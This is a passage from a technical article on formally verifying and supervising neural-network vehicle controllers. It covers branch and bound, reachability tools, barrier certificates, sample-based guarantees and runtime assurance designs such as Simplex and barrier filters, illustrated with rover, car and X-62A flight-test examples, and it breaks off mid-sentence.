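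The last step is to split at the bend. To the right of zero both terms equal $x$, to the left both equal 0, and $y$ is 0 in either case. Combining bounds with splits is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output, splits any case it can't settle from the bounds, and repeats until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time. In the worst case, every unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units would give $2^{300}$ cases. Good bounds avoid most of these splits by showing that many units stay on one side of the bend.

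The classic test problem is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its 45 networks scores five possible turn advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property is that it must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten such properties in 2017, together with a solver called Reluplex. Four of the properties are checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each problem.

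The competition's main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

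Solving 94% of these problems doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. The participants vote on which problems count. How much the input may vary also matters as much as the size of the network, and many of the input sets are very small. Some problems for the large classifier change a single pixel. In MetaRoom, a set of problems about indoor robot vision, the camera shifts by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

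Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers trained this way on small photographs. One classified 84% of its test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66% would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly and the verifier could prove this for only 35%, which is too unreliable for a self-driving car.

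Verifiers can have bugs too. The winning tool returned one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place returned 94. The organisers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the vehicle's computer rounds every result. A proof that the output stays just below a limit may therefore not hold on that computer, so engineers should require a margin.

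### Following the loop step by step

To analyse the loop, a verifier needs a precise requirement and a mathematical model of the vehicle. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements with time limits. In this notation, a cruise controller that must keep a safe gap for five seconds has to satisfy

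$$\Box_{[0,5]}\,(D_{\text{gap}} - D_{\text{safe}} \ge 0)$$

where the box means "at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds".

This requirement comes from a yearly comparison of verification tools, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. A car follows another at about 30 metres a second, and the car in front begins to slow down. The safe gap is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. A small network picks the acceleration ten times a second. The usual method is to compute reachable sets, as Ivanov and colleagues did for their racing car:

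1. Start with a box that contains all permitted starting positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's output over the whole box, using the methods above.
3. Compute every state that the cars could pass through in the next tenth of a second under any command within those bounds.
4. Check whether any of these states is unsafe.
5. Enclose the states at the end of the step in a new box or other simple shape, and repeat.

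If none of the 50 sets touches an unsafe state, the controller keeps the gap from every starting state in the first box. If one does, either the controller is unsafe or the sets are too large, and further analysis is needed to determine which. All four tools in the comparison proved this controller safe, the slowest in about three seconds.

The sets grow because each step adds some error and the next step starts from the enlarged set. For example, if a car starts up to one metre from the centre of its lane and its controller halves the distance at each step, the car is within a millimetre of the centre after ten steps. Interval arithmetic, however, adds a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 to a position between −1 and 1, so it includes cases where a car on the left receives the correction meant for a car on the right. This is the same mistake as in the ReLU example, and it compounds at each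 step, so the computed range grows to ±1.5 metres after one step and ±58 metres after ten.

Tools reduce the error by keeping formulas that link the command to the state, and by splitting the starting box into smaller ones. Both take time. The table gives results and computation times for three tools. "Smaller start" means the tool proved the property only from a smaller set of starting states.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
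|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe gap for 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height within 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Smaller start |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit for 40 s | Not proved | No result | Smaller start |
| Balance a pole on a cart, judged after 8 to 10 s | Smaller start, 227 s | Not proved | No result |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
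| The same, trained for robustness | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |

JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor's controller only by cutting the starting ranges of position and velocity to a hundredth of their original width in all six dimensions, which left a trillionth of the original volume. The pole-balancing task is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so covering ten seconds means analyzing 500 control steps. In the docking task, simulated runs look stable, but the reachable sets that CORA computes grow very rapidly.

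The two rows for the robot suggest that developers can reduce verification time by changing how they train the network. Both rows cover the same vehicle and task, but one network was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states. CORA needed two seconds for that network and seven minutes for the other.

A failed proof can be useful if it comes with a counterexample. Three tools each took under seven seconds to find that the controller of a simple simulated aeroplane could leave its permitted range.

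Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge the comparison's limits. None of the controllers has more than 1,000 units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The 12 tasks and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach got faster. The difficulty of verification depends on more than size. Judging by its layers, the quadrotor network has about 9,000 weights, over four times as many as RAPTOR. But a verifier would have to include RAPTOR's memory in the state and cover all the different aircraft it is meant to fly, whereas the networks in the comparison have no memory and each controls one fixed model.

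### Barrier certificates

Reachable sets normally give a result for a few seconds. A barrier certificate can cover a drive of any length. It is a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state $x$ of the vehicle and satisfies three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state, so every run begins in the region where $B$ is zero or negative.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state, so that region contains no accidents.
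- Wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, the controller makes $B$ fall or stay constant, so no run can leave the region.

In symbols, if the vehicle moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$ under the learned policy $\pi$, the third condition is

$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \le 0 \quad \text{wherever } B(x) \ge 0$$

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ and distance $d$, with brakes that can slow it by 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/8$, so a natural choice is the stopping distance minus the distance available:

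$$B = \frac{v^2}{8} - d$$

A car that starts with enough room to stop satisfies the first condition. A car that has driven into the obstacle has a negative $d$ and therefore a positive $B$, as the second requires. For the third, when the car brakes at $b$, $B$ changes at the rate $v(1 - b/4)$, which is zero or negative whenever $b$ is at least 4. The remaining step is to prove that the network commands braking of at least 4 m/s² in every state where the stopping distance equals or exceeds the distance available. This can be checked from the output of a network with two inputs, without computing the car's trajectory, and the verifiers in VNN-COMP can often do it in seconds.

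A real network decides only at intervals. At 12 metres a second, a car travels 1.2 metres between decisions a tenth of a second apart, so it can cross the line $B = 0$ before the network responds. The designer has to either add a margin for this or prove the third condition from one decision to the next.

For most vehicles, no one can write $B$ down by hand. Developers can instead train a second network to serve as $B$, then use a verifier to check that the conditions hold throughout a bounded region of states, not just close to recorded data. A set of such problems in VNN-COMP covers control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Failing to find a $B$ does not prove the controller unsafe, since a safe controller may have a certificate that the search missed. Engineers also use barrier functions to filter commands while the vehicle is operating, but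 the certificates described here are checked before it moves.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a controller that fails verification changes the whole controller and may introduce new faults. Blocking the last command before a crash doesn't help if the car was already going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that searches for the earlier decision that needs to change.

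ReachECO works on controllers that divide the states into cells and assign one command to each cell. This makes the reachable sets easier to compute, because the command is known exactly within a cell. When a reachable set includes an unsafe state, the algorithm tries other commands in the last step. If none leads to safety, it goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer. A solver then picks one command per cell so that all the repairs work together, and the verifier checks the controller again. If the next reachable set fits entirely inside the current one and no unsafe state has been found, the proof holds for all later time.

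Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers in this way. Before repair, the controllers avoided a collision in about 96% of the situations where one was avoidable. When ReachECO was given the states in which a crash is unavoidable, verification and repair took about two seconds and changed 8% of the controller's behaviour. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on its failures also produced one that could be proved safe, but changed 97% of its behaviour. Without being given those states, and with full braking as the only repair it tried, ReachECO took 19 seconds. The controllers' average reward also rose.

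In a second case, a simulated car had no unsafe run in 1,000 trials, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The algorithm changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the trials missed a rare fault in those cells or whether the reachable sets were too large, which would make the violation a false alarm. An assessor might accept this uncertainty, since the repair was small and the repaired controller has a proof.

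ReachECO also certified three controllers for a version of the docking task that the tools above failed on. These were special cell-based controllers, so the result doesn't apply to the original network. The method has so far worked only on simple simulated vehicles with few state variables, and its bounds on their motion are specific to each task.

### Guarantees from samples

With more state variables, reachable sets become impractical, and researchers turn to random samples. The result is then a statement with two numbers: the risk $\epsilon$ that a new sample violates the property, and the chance $\beta$ that the samples were misleading. For a method called scenario optimisation, a sufficient number of samples is

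$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of quantities to estimate. With one quantity, a risk of 10% and a confidence of 99.9%, this comes to about 158. Higher confidence is cheap, because $\beta$ appears inside a logarithm. Lower risk is expensive, and a risk of one in a million would take about 16 million samples.

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, March 2026) tests a learned policy in a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables in all. Before the race, the researchers estimated how far apart two nearby starting states can drift, and used this to mark a region in which the policy should overtake safely. The region is conservative, so during the race the system tries to enlarge it near the drone. It draws 158 states from a ball at the edge of the region and simulates each. If any fails, it shrinks the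 ball to exclude the failure and draws again, until a whole batch succeeds. Outside both the region and the ball, a model-based controller takes over and steers the drone back, but without a guarantee.

In 500 simulated starts, this combination succeeded more often than the alternatives, including the learned policy alone. The guarantee is weak because it allows up to 10% of sampled states to be both unsafe and marked as safe. If the marked region contained 20% of the sampled states, half of those could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The computation also took an average of 126 milliseconds per step on a desktop machine with a powerful graphics card, but the drone needed a command every 100 milliseconds.

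The guarantee applies only to new states drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Smith and colleagues state that it doesn't cover the states the drone reaches in flight. They sampled states uniformly, but a racing drone spends its time near its opponent and the gate, where failures are probably more common.

A guarantee is also possible without a known model of the vehicle. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, February 2026) trains one network to predict how the vehicle moves and another to control it. It then measures the prediction errors on 1,000 fresh runs and sets margins large enough to cover 90% of them, a technique called conformal prediction. If the predicted path stays safe even when widened by these margins, the method counts the starting state as verified.

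Conformal prediction requires no assumption about the physics or the network, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that a new run is no more likely than any earlier one to have an unusually large error. Calibrating in still air and then flying the drone in gusts breaks this assumption. So does changing the control policy, because the new policy takes the vehicle into different states.

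Ma and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including lane following and flying a quadrotor. When balancing a pole, their controller kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while the alternatives had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, some of the alternatives had equally good guarantees, but only because those controllers had learned to keep the drone roughly in place.

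The size of the guarantee is easy to overlook. With 2,000 test starts and the published settings, the bound on the probability of a safe run is

$$\left(\frac{\text{verified starts}}{2000} - 0.03\right) \times 0.90 \times 0.95$$

Even if all 2,000 starts pass, this is only 0.83. Just reducing the sampling term from 0.03 to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million starts. The theorem also assumes 90% coverage for each starting state separately. Standard conformal prediction provides that coverage only on average, so accurate predictions in easy situations can compensate for bad ones in hard situations.

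A proof that a property holds in every state rules out rare exceptions, as long as the vehicle behaves like its model, whereas a guarantee based on samples allows exceptions without identifying them. A risk of a few per cent might be acceptable for a rover, but a car in traffic needs a risk so low that sampling methods would require millions of samples, all drawn from the right distribution.

### What the proofs leave out

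The largest gap is the camera, because no formula describes all the images that a street can produce. One workaround replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues include a problem in which such a network takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and generates what the camera would see. This network and the controller are joined into a single network with four inputs, which is small enough to analyse. The proof then covers every image that the second network can generate, but it doesn't cover conditions that network never learned to draw, which might include glare on wet concrete.

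The model of the vehicle can also be wrong, even when every line of the proof is correct. In the braking example, the certificate assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 3 m/s², and then $B$ rises while the car brakes. A car that starts braking at 12 m/s with 18 metres to go, exactly enough according to the certificate, would then hit the obstacle at 6 m/s. The model also includes timing. Three tools proved that one pendulum controller meets its requirement, and a fourth showed that it doesn't, because the fourth modelled the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds.

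A proof also needs a model of other road users. The cruise control results above assume that the car in front slows in one particular way or, in the work of Kresse and colleagues, that it keeps a constant speed. Such assumptions can change the result, as they did for a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet a second, CORA proved that it avoids the intruder over ten steps if the pilot always picks the middle permitted acceleration. When the pilot picks the least favourable one, CORA found a violation. A verifier can allow for every response within a range, but the reachable sets then grow faster. For pedestrians, a range covering everything they could physically do would leave the car hardly able to move in a busy street. A narrower range lets the car drive, but pedestrians may act outside it.

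Some levels are too large to verify. Verifiers have analysed a network of 138 million parameters, but only for small changes to given images, and not in a loop with a vehicle. The vision-language model in LiteVLA-H is nearly twice that size, although it is small for its kind. Even with a larger computer, verifiers would still need a written property to prove.

What can be proved about a level today therefore depends on its input. A small network that tracks a path from a few measured numbers can be verified for seconds at a time from a limited set of starting states, or for longer if someone finds a barrier certificate. For a learned manoeuvre level that receives a short list of distances and speeds, bounds on the output can plausibly be proved, though any proof of its safety in traffic still depends on the model of the other drivers. Proofs for a perception network cover slight changes to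 particular images, and there is no useful proof for a planner that reasons in language.

In the drone that Tayar and colleagues built, this leaves the language model unproved, and RAPTOR too until someone extends the tools to handle its memory. The supervisor between them is ordinary code, so an engineer can prove that it never releases a goal outside its box. Waymo's car has fewer components that suit this kind of proof. The natural candidate is the onboard layer that validates the trajectory, provided that it receives correct information about what is on the road.

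## Checking plans and commands during operation, and switching to a fallback

When engineers can't prove that a learned controller is safe, they can still check its decisions while the vehicle is moving. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a monitor detects when the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit and a fallback overrides the controller. Engineers then need proofs only for the monitor and the fallback, and they can keep both simple.

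The classic design, called Simplex, has four parts:

- a learned controller, which proposes commands;
- a monitor, which predicts where each command would take the vehicle;
- a switching rule, which determines when to override the command;
- a fallback, a controller simple enough to verify, such as one that brakes to a stop.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the first controller produces its commands, so the same design can supervise a network or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that supervises fighter pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

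This is one of the clearest cases in which modules make a safety argument easier. Developers can retrain the learned controller every week without repeating the proof for the monitor and the fallback, because that proof assumes nothing about the learned controller. The proof does assume that the sensors, brakes and vehicle model are accurate enough. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that developers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

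For aircraft, the standards body ASTM International has published this approach as F3269, a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of systems that contain complex functions. These are functions that developers can't assure by the usual methods, and they include most learned policies. Under F3269, the rigorous evidence covers the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions that take over.

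### Switching while the fallback can still work

A vehicle can be within every limit at this moment and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle inside a smaller set of states, the safe set $S$, from which the fallback can still prevent an accident. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule in this form:

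$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{learned}} & \text{if it keeps the next state in } S \\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the vehicle starts in $S$ and the fallback keeps it there after taking over, the vehicle stays in $S$ whatever the learned controller proposes.

For a car whose fallback is braking, the safe set follows from the stopping distance. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $a$, the car needs

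$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 90 metres to stop, 15 for the delay and 75 for braking. If its sensors detect obstacles reliably only up to 80 metres away, the car is already outside the safe set when a stationary obstacle comes into range, and even a perfect monitor can't prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to limit speed even on an empty road, to about 28 m/s in this case and about 20 m/s on a wet road where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s².

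The monitor also has to account for how the car will move before the next check. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 25 m/s, a speed from which it needs 64.6 metres to stop. If the car holds that speed, it travels 2.5 metres before the next check, so the monitor can allow this only if the obstacle is at least 67.1 metres away. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would require 68.0 metres. At 67.5 metres, the car may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 67 metres it must brake. If the monitor waited until 60 metres to brake, the car would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

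For an aircraft near a mountain, where no such simple formula applies, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe. The fallback might end with a car stopped, a multirotor drone hovering in place, or a fixed-wing aircraft flying in a circle. A longer simulation finds more safe states, so the monitor intervenes less often, but prediction errors also grow with its length.

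The switching rule must also specify when the learned controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the vehicle is inside the safe set again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators and alarms passengers. The usual remedy is to latch the fallback, so that it stays in control until a separate condition holds, such as a complete stop. Overrides also complicate the use of learned controllers with memory, such as RAPTOR, because the memory would record motion caused by commands the controller did not issue. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies learned drone navigation under such interruptions.

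### Shields and barrier filters

Simplex replaces the learned command completely. Two other methods leave the learned controller some choice.

Before each decision, a shield removes from the list of possible actions any that could lead to a violation, according to a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The policy picks from the rest. For instance, if a cyclist is alongside on the right, the shield removes "change lane right", and the policy can still choose to follow, slow down or move left. Developers can also use a shield during training so that the policy explores without crashing. A policy trained this way may never learn to avoid danger on its own, and would then be unsafe without the shield.

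Steering angles and accelerations are continuous, so there is no list to shorten. A control barrier function filter instead finds the safe command closest to the learned one. It uses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the safe set (the opposite sign from the barrier certificate $B$ earlier) and solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

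The command $u$ must also be within the vehicle's physical limits. The constraint allows $h$ to shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly $h$ may shrink.

For the braking car, $h$ can be the room to spare, meaning the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. Ignoring the delay, this is $h = d - v^2/12$, and the constraint becomes a limit on acceleration:

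$$u \le \frac{6\alpha h}{v} - 6$$

The table gives the results at 20 m/s with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second.

| Room to spare | Barrier filter | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Accelerate by at most 3 m/s² | Any command |
| 40 m | No acceleration | Any command |
| 20 m | Brake at 3 m/s² or more | Any command |
| 0 m | Brake at 6 m/s² | Brake at 6 m/s² |

The filter is smoother but intervenes much earlier. With $\alpha = 2$, it would let the car hold its speed until 10 metres remained, and then brake more sharply. On the wet road, the filter in the table would start to require more braking than the car can deliver when 20 metres remained.

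Researchers disagree about which method is best. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering, or rapid alternation, with switching, and regard filters as smooth but more computationally demanding. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) reports chattering with barrier filters too, and favors Simplex when computing power and time are limited.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways to protect learned policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Both used the same worst-case estimate of the drones' states. Applying a barrier filter to the policies' commands produced no measurable safety improvement, while correcting the policies' inputs to the worst case consistent with the data cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. The policies had learned to resolve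 conflicts over several steps, but the filter considered one step at a time and discarded those manoeuvres. A filter can therefore satisfy its own constraint at each step and still make a good policy worse. Correcting the inputs does not guarantee safety either, because the policy may respond badly to the corrected inputs.

### Checking a rover's path

The check can also come earlier, when the controller has proposed a path but the vehicle hasn't started along it. NASA's Perseverance rover works this way on Mars. Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe its navigation software, ENav, which contains no learned component:

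1. Stereo cameras produce a height map of the ground around the rover.
2. ENav lists candidate paths about six metres long. In the default set there are 1,694, each made of a turn on the spot followed by two arcs.
3. It ranks them by estimated driving time and roughness of the terrain.
4. Starting from the top, a check called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE) examines the rover's position every 25 centimetres along the path.
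5. The rover drives only the first metre of the chosen path, or turns up to 30 degrees, and then plans again.

At each position, ACE finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could touch. From these it computes bounds on the rover's tilt, suspension angles and clearance under its belly. If any bound breaks a limit, ENav rejects the path. Because ACE computes bounds rather than exact values, ENav may reject a passable path.

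The check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds per position on the rover's computer, so checking every candidate would take over three minutes. If ENav hasn't found a path by the time the rover finishes its current move, the rover has to stop and wait. In simulations, this happened in about 20% of planning cycles on difficult terrain.

*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to shorten the search. The network predicts from the height map where ACE would reject the rover at each of eight headings. ENav uses these predictions to rank the paths, but ACE must still approve the path the rover drives, so a wrong prediction can't send the rover over a rock that ACE would have rejected. If the network wrongly favours a dangerous path, ACE rejects it and the rover loses some time. If the network ranks a good path too low, the rover may take a longer route.

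In simulations on terrain that Perseverance had photographed, the average number of checks per planning cycle fell from 284 to 43 on one drive and from 271 to 28 on another, the tenfold reduction that the paper highlights. Some of this reduction probably comes from removing a minimum number of checks. Standard ENav keeps searching for a better path until it has made at least 275 checks, while MLNav in these runs stopped at the first acceptable path. On easy synthetic terrain, removing the minimum cut the checks from 275 to 74 without the network, and adding the network cut them further to 39. On difficult synthetic terrain with the minimum in place, the network reduced the checks by only 25%.

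The safety result is more convincing than the speed result because it follows from the design. No simulated run failed by breaking a safety limit; the failures were timeouts or cases where the planner found no path. However, the guarantee covers only the shape of the ground, because that is all ACE checks. In 2009, the rover Spirit got permanently stuck in soft sand, and a height map alone doesn't show how soft the sand is.

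A rover's operators have hours to check a plan before sending it. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Claude had planned, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude studied orbital images and slope data, then wrote the waypoints as commands in the rover's command language. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables.

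That number measures how much the engineers compared, not how likely they were to catch a bad route. A simulation can miss a hazard that is absent from its terrain model. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that human reviewers made a small correction of this kind. Ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover drivers divided the route more finely there. On Mars, the rover's automatic navigation still steered around obstacles between the waypoints. The plan therefore went through several checks that used different information, and none had to finish within milliseconds.

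### Checking a car's plan

A language model that plans for a car in traffic may take seconds to answer, so its plan can be out of date when it arrives. In *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026), the model chooses a manoeuvre for the next few seconds and states when it remains valid, for example while the gap ahead is at least 12 metres, and when to abort it, for example if the time to collision drops below 2 seconds. A faster program checks these conditions at each step. If a validity condition fails or an abort condition is met, the program switches the car to a fallback action and requests a new plan from the model.

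Reusing plans hides the delay in the model's answers. The lag fell from 3.07 seconds when the car used each plan for one second to about zero when it used each plan for four seconds. However, longer plans also reduced the car's average speed, from 73 km/h with one-second plans to 50 km/h with twelve-second plans.

There were no collisions, but each setting had only ten simulated runs of 20 steps on an ordinary highway. Language models that drove directly, without reusable plans, also avoided collisions. Qiu and Schotten don't claim the system is safer than these models, but they attribute its safety to the validity and abort conditions. The experiments can't establish this because none of them tested the system without those conditions.

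The thresholds for abort conditions also matter. A car at 20 m/s that is two seconds from a stationary obstacle has 40 metres left, but needs 43 metres to stop with the delay and braking used earlier. A two-second abort condition would therefore trigger too late, and if the software checks only once a second, as in these simulations, the car could travel up to another 20 metres before the abort. Software can confirm that a condition is well formed and still true, but an engineer has to make sure that it leaves the fallback enough room.

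In Waymo's commercial robotaxis, an independent onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Waymo calls this layer both "AI-based" and a "hard backstop".

These descriptions are compatible only under certain conditions. Suppose a learned part predicts that a pedestrian will step off the kerb, and ordinary code then rejects any trajectory that comes within a metre of the predicted position. The code enforces the limit strictly, but if the prediction is wrong, it keeps the car away from the wrong place. If instead a network scores the whole trajectory as safe or unsafe, the layer has the same verification problem as the planner. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, but doesn't specify which parts of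 the check are learned or what the car does after a rejection. An assessor would need to know both, and also whether the layer has its own perception or relies on the planner's list of objects.

Waymo cites the layer as a reason not to let one network drive from pixels to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios notes that stricter standards would also favour Waymo over newer rivals. Waymo has more experience operating driverless cars than those rivals, but it hasn't published a comparison that would let outsiders test Thirumalai's claim.

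DRIVE AV, NVIDIA's software for carmakers, runs two complete stacks. One is a safety-certified classical stack for perception and planning, and the other is an end-to-end stack with Alpamayo, a model that combines vision, language and driving actions. DRIVE AV is in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a human driver still supervises it. In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA says it pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks".

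A second stack can drive the car to a safer place instead of just stopping it. But it is hard to decide which stack to follow when they disagree. If the end-to-end stack plans to turn round before a burning vehicle and the classical stack detects a clear lane, a rule that always follows the classical stack loses the benefit of the learned one. Always choosing the slower option avoids this, but the car then makes every needless stop that either stack plans. The classical stack also gives little protection if both stacks use the same cameras and the sun blinds them.

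### What took over in flight tests

The best-known flight tests of learned policies took place on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), AI agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it began two weeks of tests against a human-piloted F-16. The agents' predecessors had won all five of their simulated dogfights against human pilots, but they had not been trained to follow safety rules, such as limits that keep the aircraft from breaking.

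The real aircraft had two safeguards outside the AI. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s, monitors over 200 limits and stayed unchanged for the AI flights. The aircraft also carried safety pilots, who could disengage the AI independently. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. That statement doesn't establish how often the automatic trips intervened.

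Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give far more detail about an intervention on the same aircraft, but the controller they supervised was a human pilot. In September 2024, they tested a safety filter based on barrier functions in 14 scenarios over five flights. Their fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees. The filter simulates this turn from the current state and finds how close it would bring the aircraft to a limit. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

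$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

When the aircraft is far from the limit, $h$ is large, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot has control. $\lambda$ rises to 1 at the limit, where the fallback has control. The constant $\beta$ sets how abruptly control shifts between them. The method avoids solving an optimisation problem in flight.

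In one test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a virtual wall in the air. About 25 seconds into the recording, the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the jet banked until it was flying along the fence. Between about 35 and 60 seconds, the pilot tried to roll into the fence, but the filter had almost full control and kept the jet parallel to it. In another test, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between them, and the pilot always kept partial control.

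The tests also exposed weaknesses. The jet exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g because the model of its actuators was too simple. It also bobbed near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. Stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The filter also started to intervene quite far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, which is reasonable for limits with some margin. An assessor would still want any g-limit that protects the structure to allow for the overshoot.

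The tests don't show how a learned policy would behave under the same filter. A pilot who feels the filter intervene can adapt, but a network trained without such overrides may keep issuing the same commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a barrier filter with a neural-network controller for the X-62A, but in simulation.

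AI agents have taken on harder tasks in more recent flights. In April 2026, they flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, says that AI agents now also fly converted standard F-16s, and that the pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. A small drone has no pilot on board as a fallback.

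Small drones usually get a simpler check. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) connects a language model to real aircraft through a server that enforces a geofence. In one flight, the testers used a script, rather than the language model, to send a target 30 metres outside the fence. The server refused it, and the drone held its position and then landed normally.

None of these reports describes an automatic fallback taking control from a learned policy in flight. The closest real case is Tayar and colleagues' drone, whose supervisor twice withheld a goal from the planner. A well-trained policy may take a long time to make a dangerous mistake, so scripted misbehaviour is useful for testing a monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes plans for flight tests with the neural network and with a scripted controller that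 would exercise collision avoidance and the geofence. Scripted tests can show that the switch and the fallback work, but not that the monitor recognises the mistakes a network would make.

### When one cause defeats both safeguards

The numerical case for a monitor usually multiplies two small probabilities. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one mistake in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the rate of undetected mistakes is

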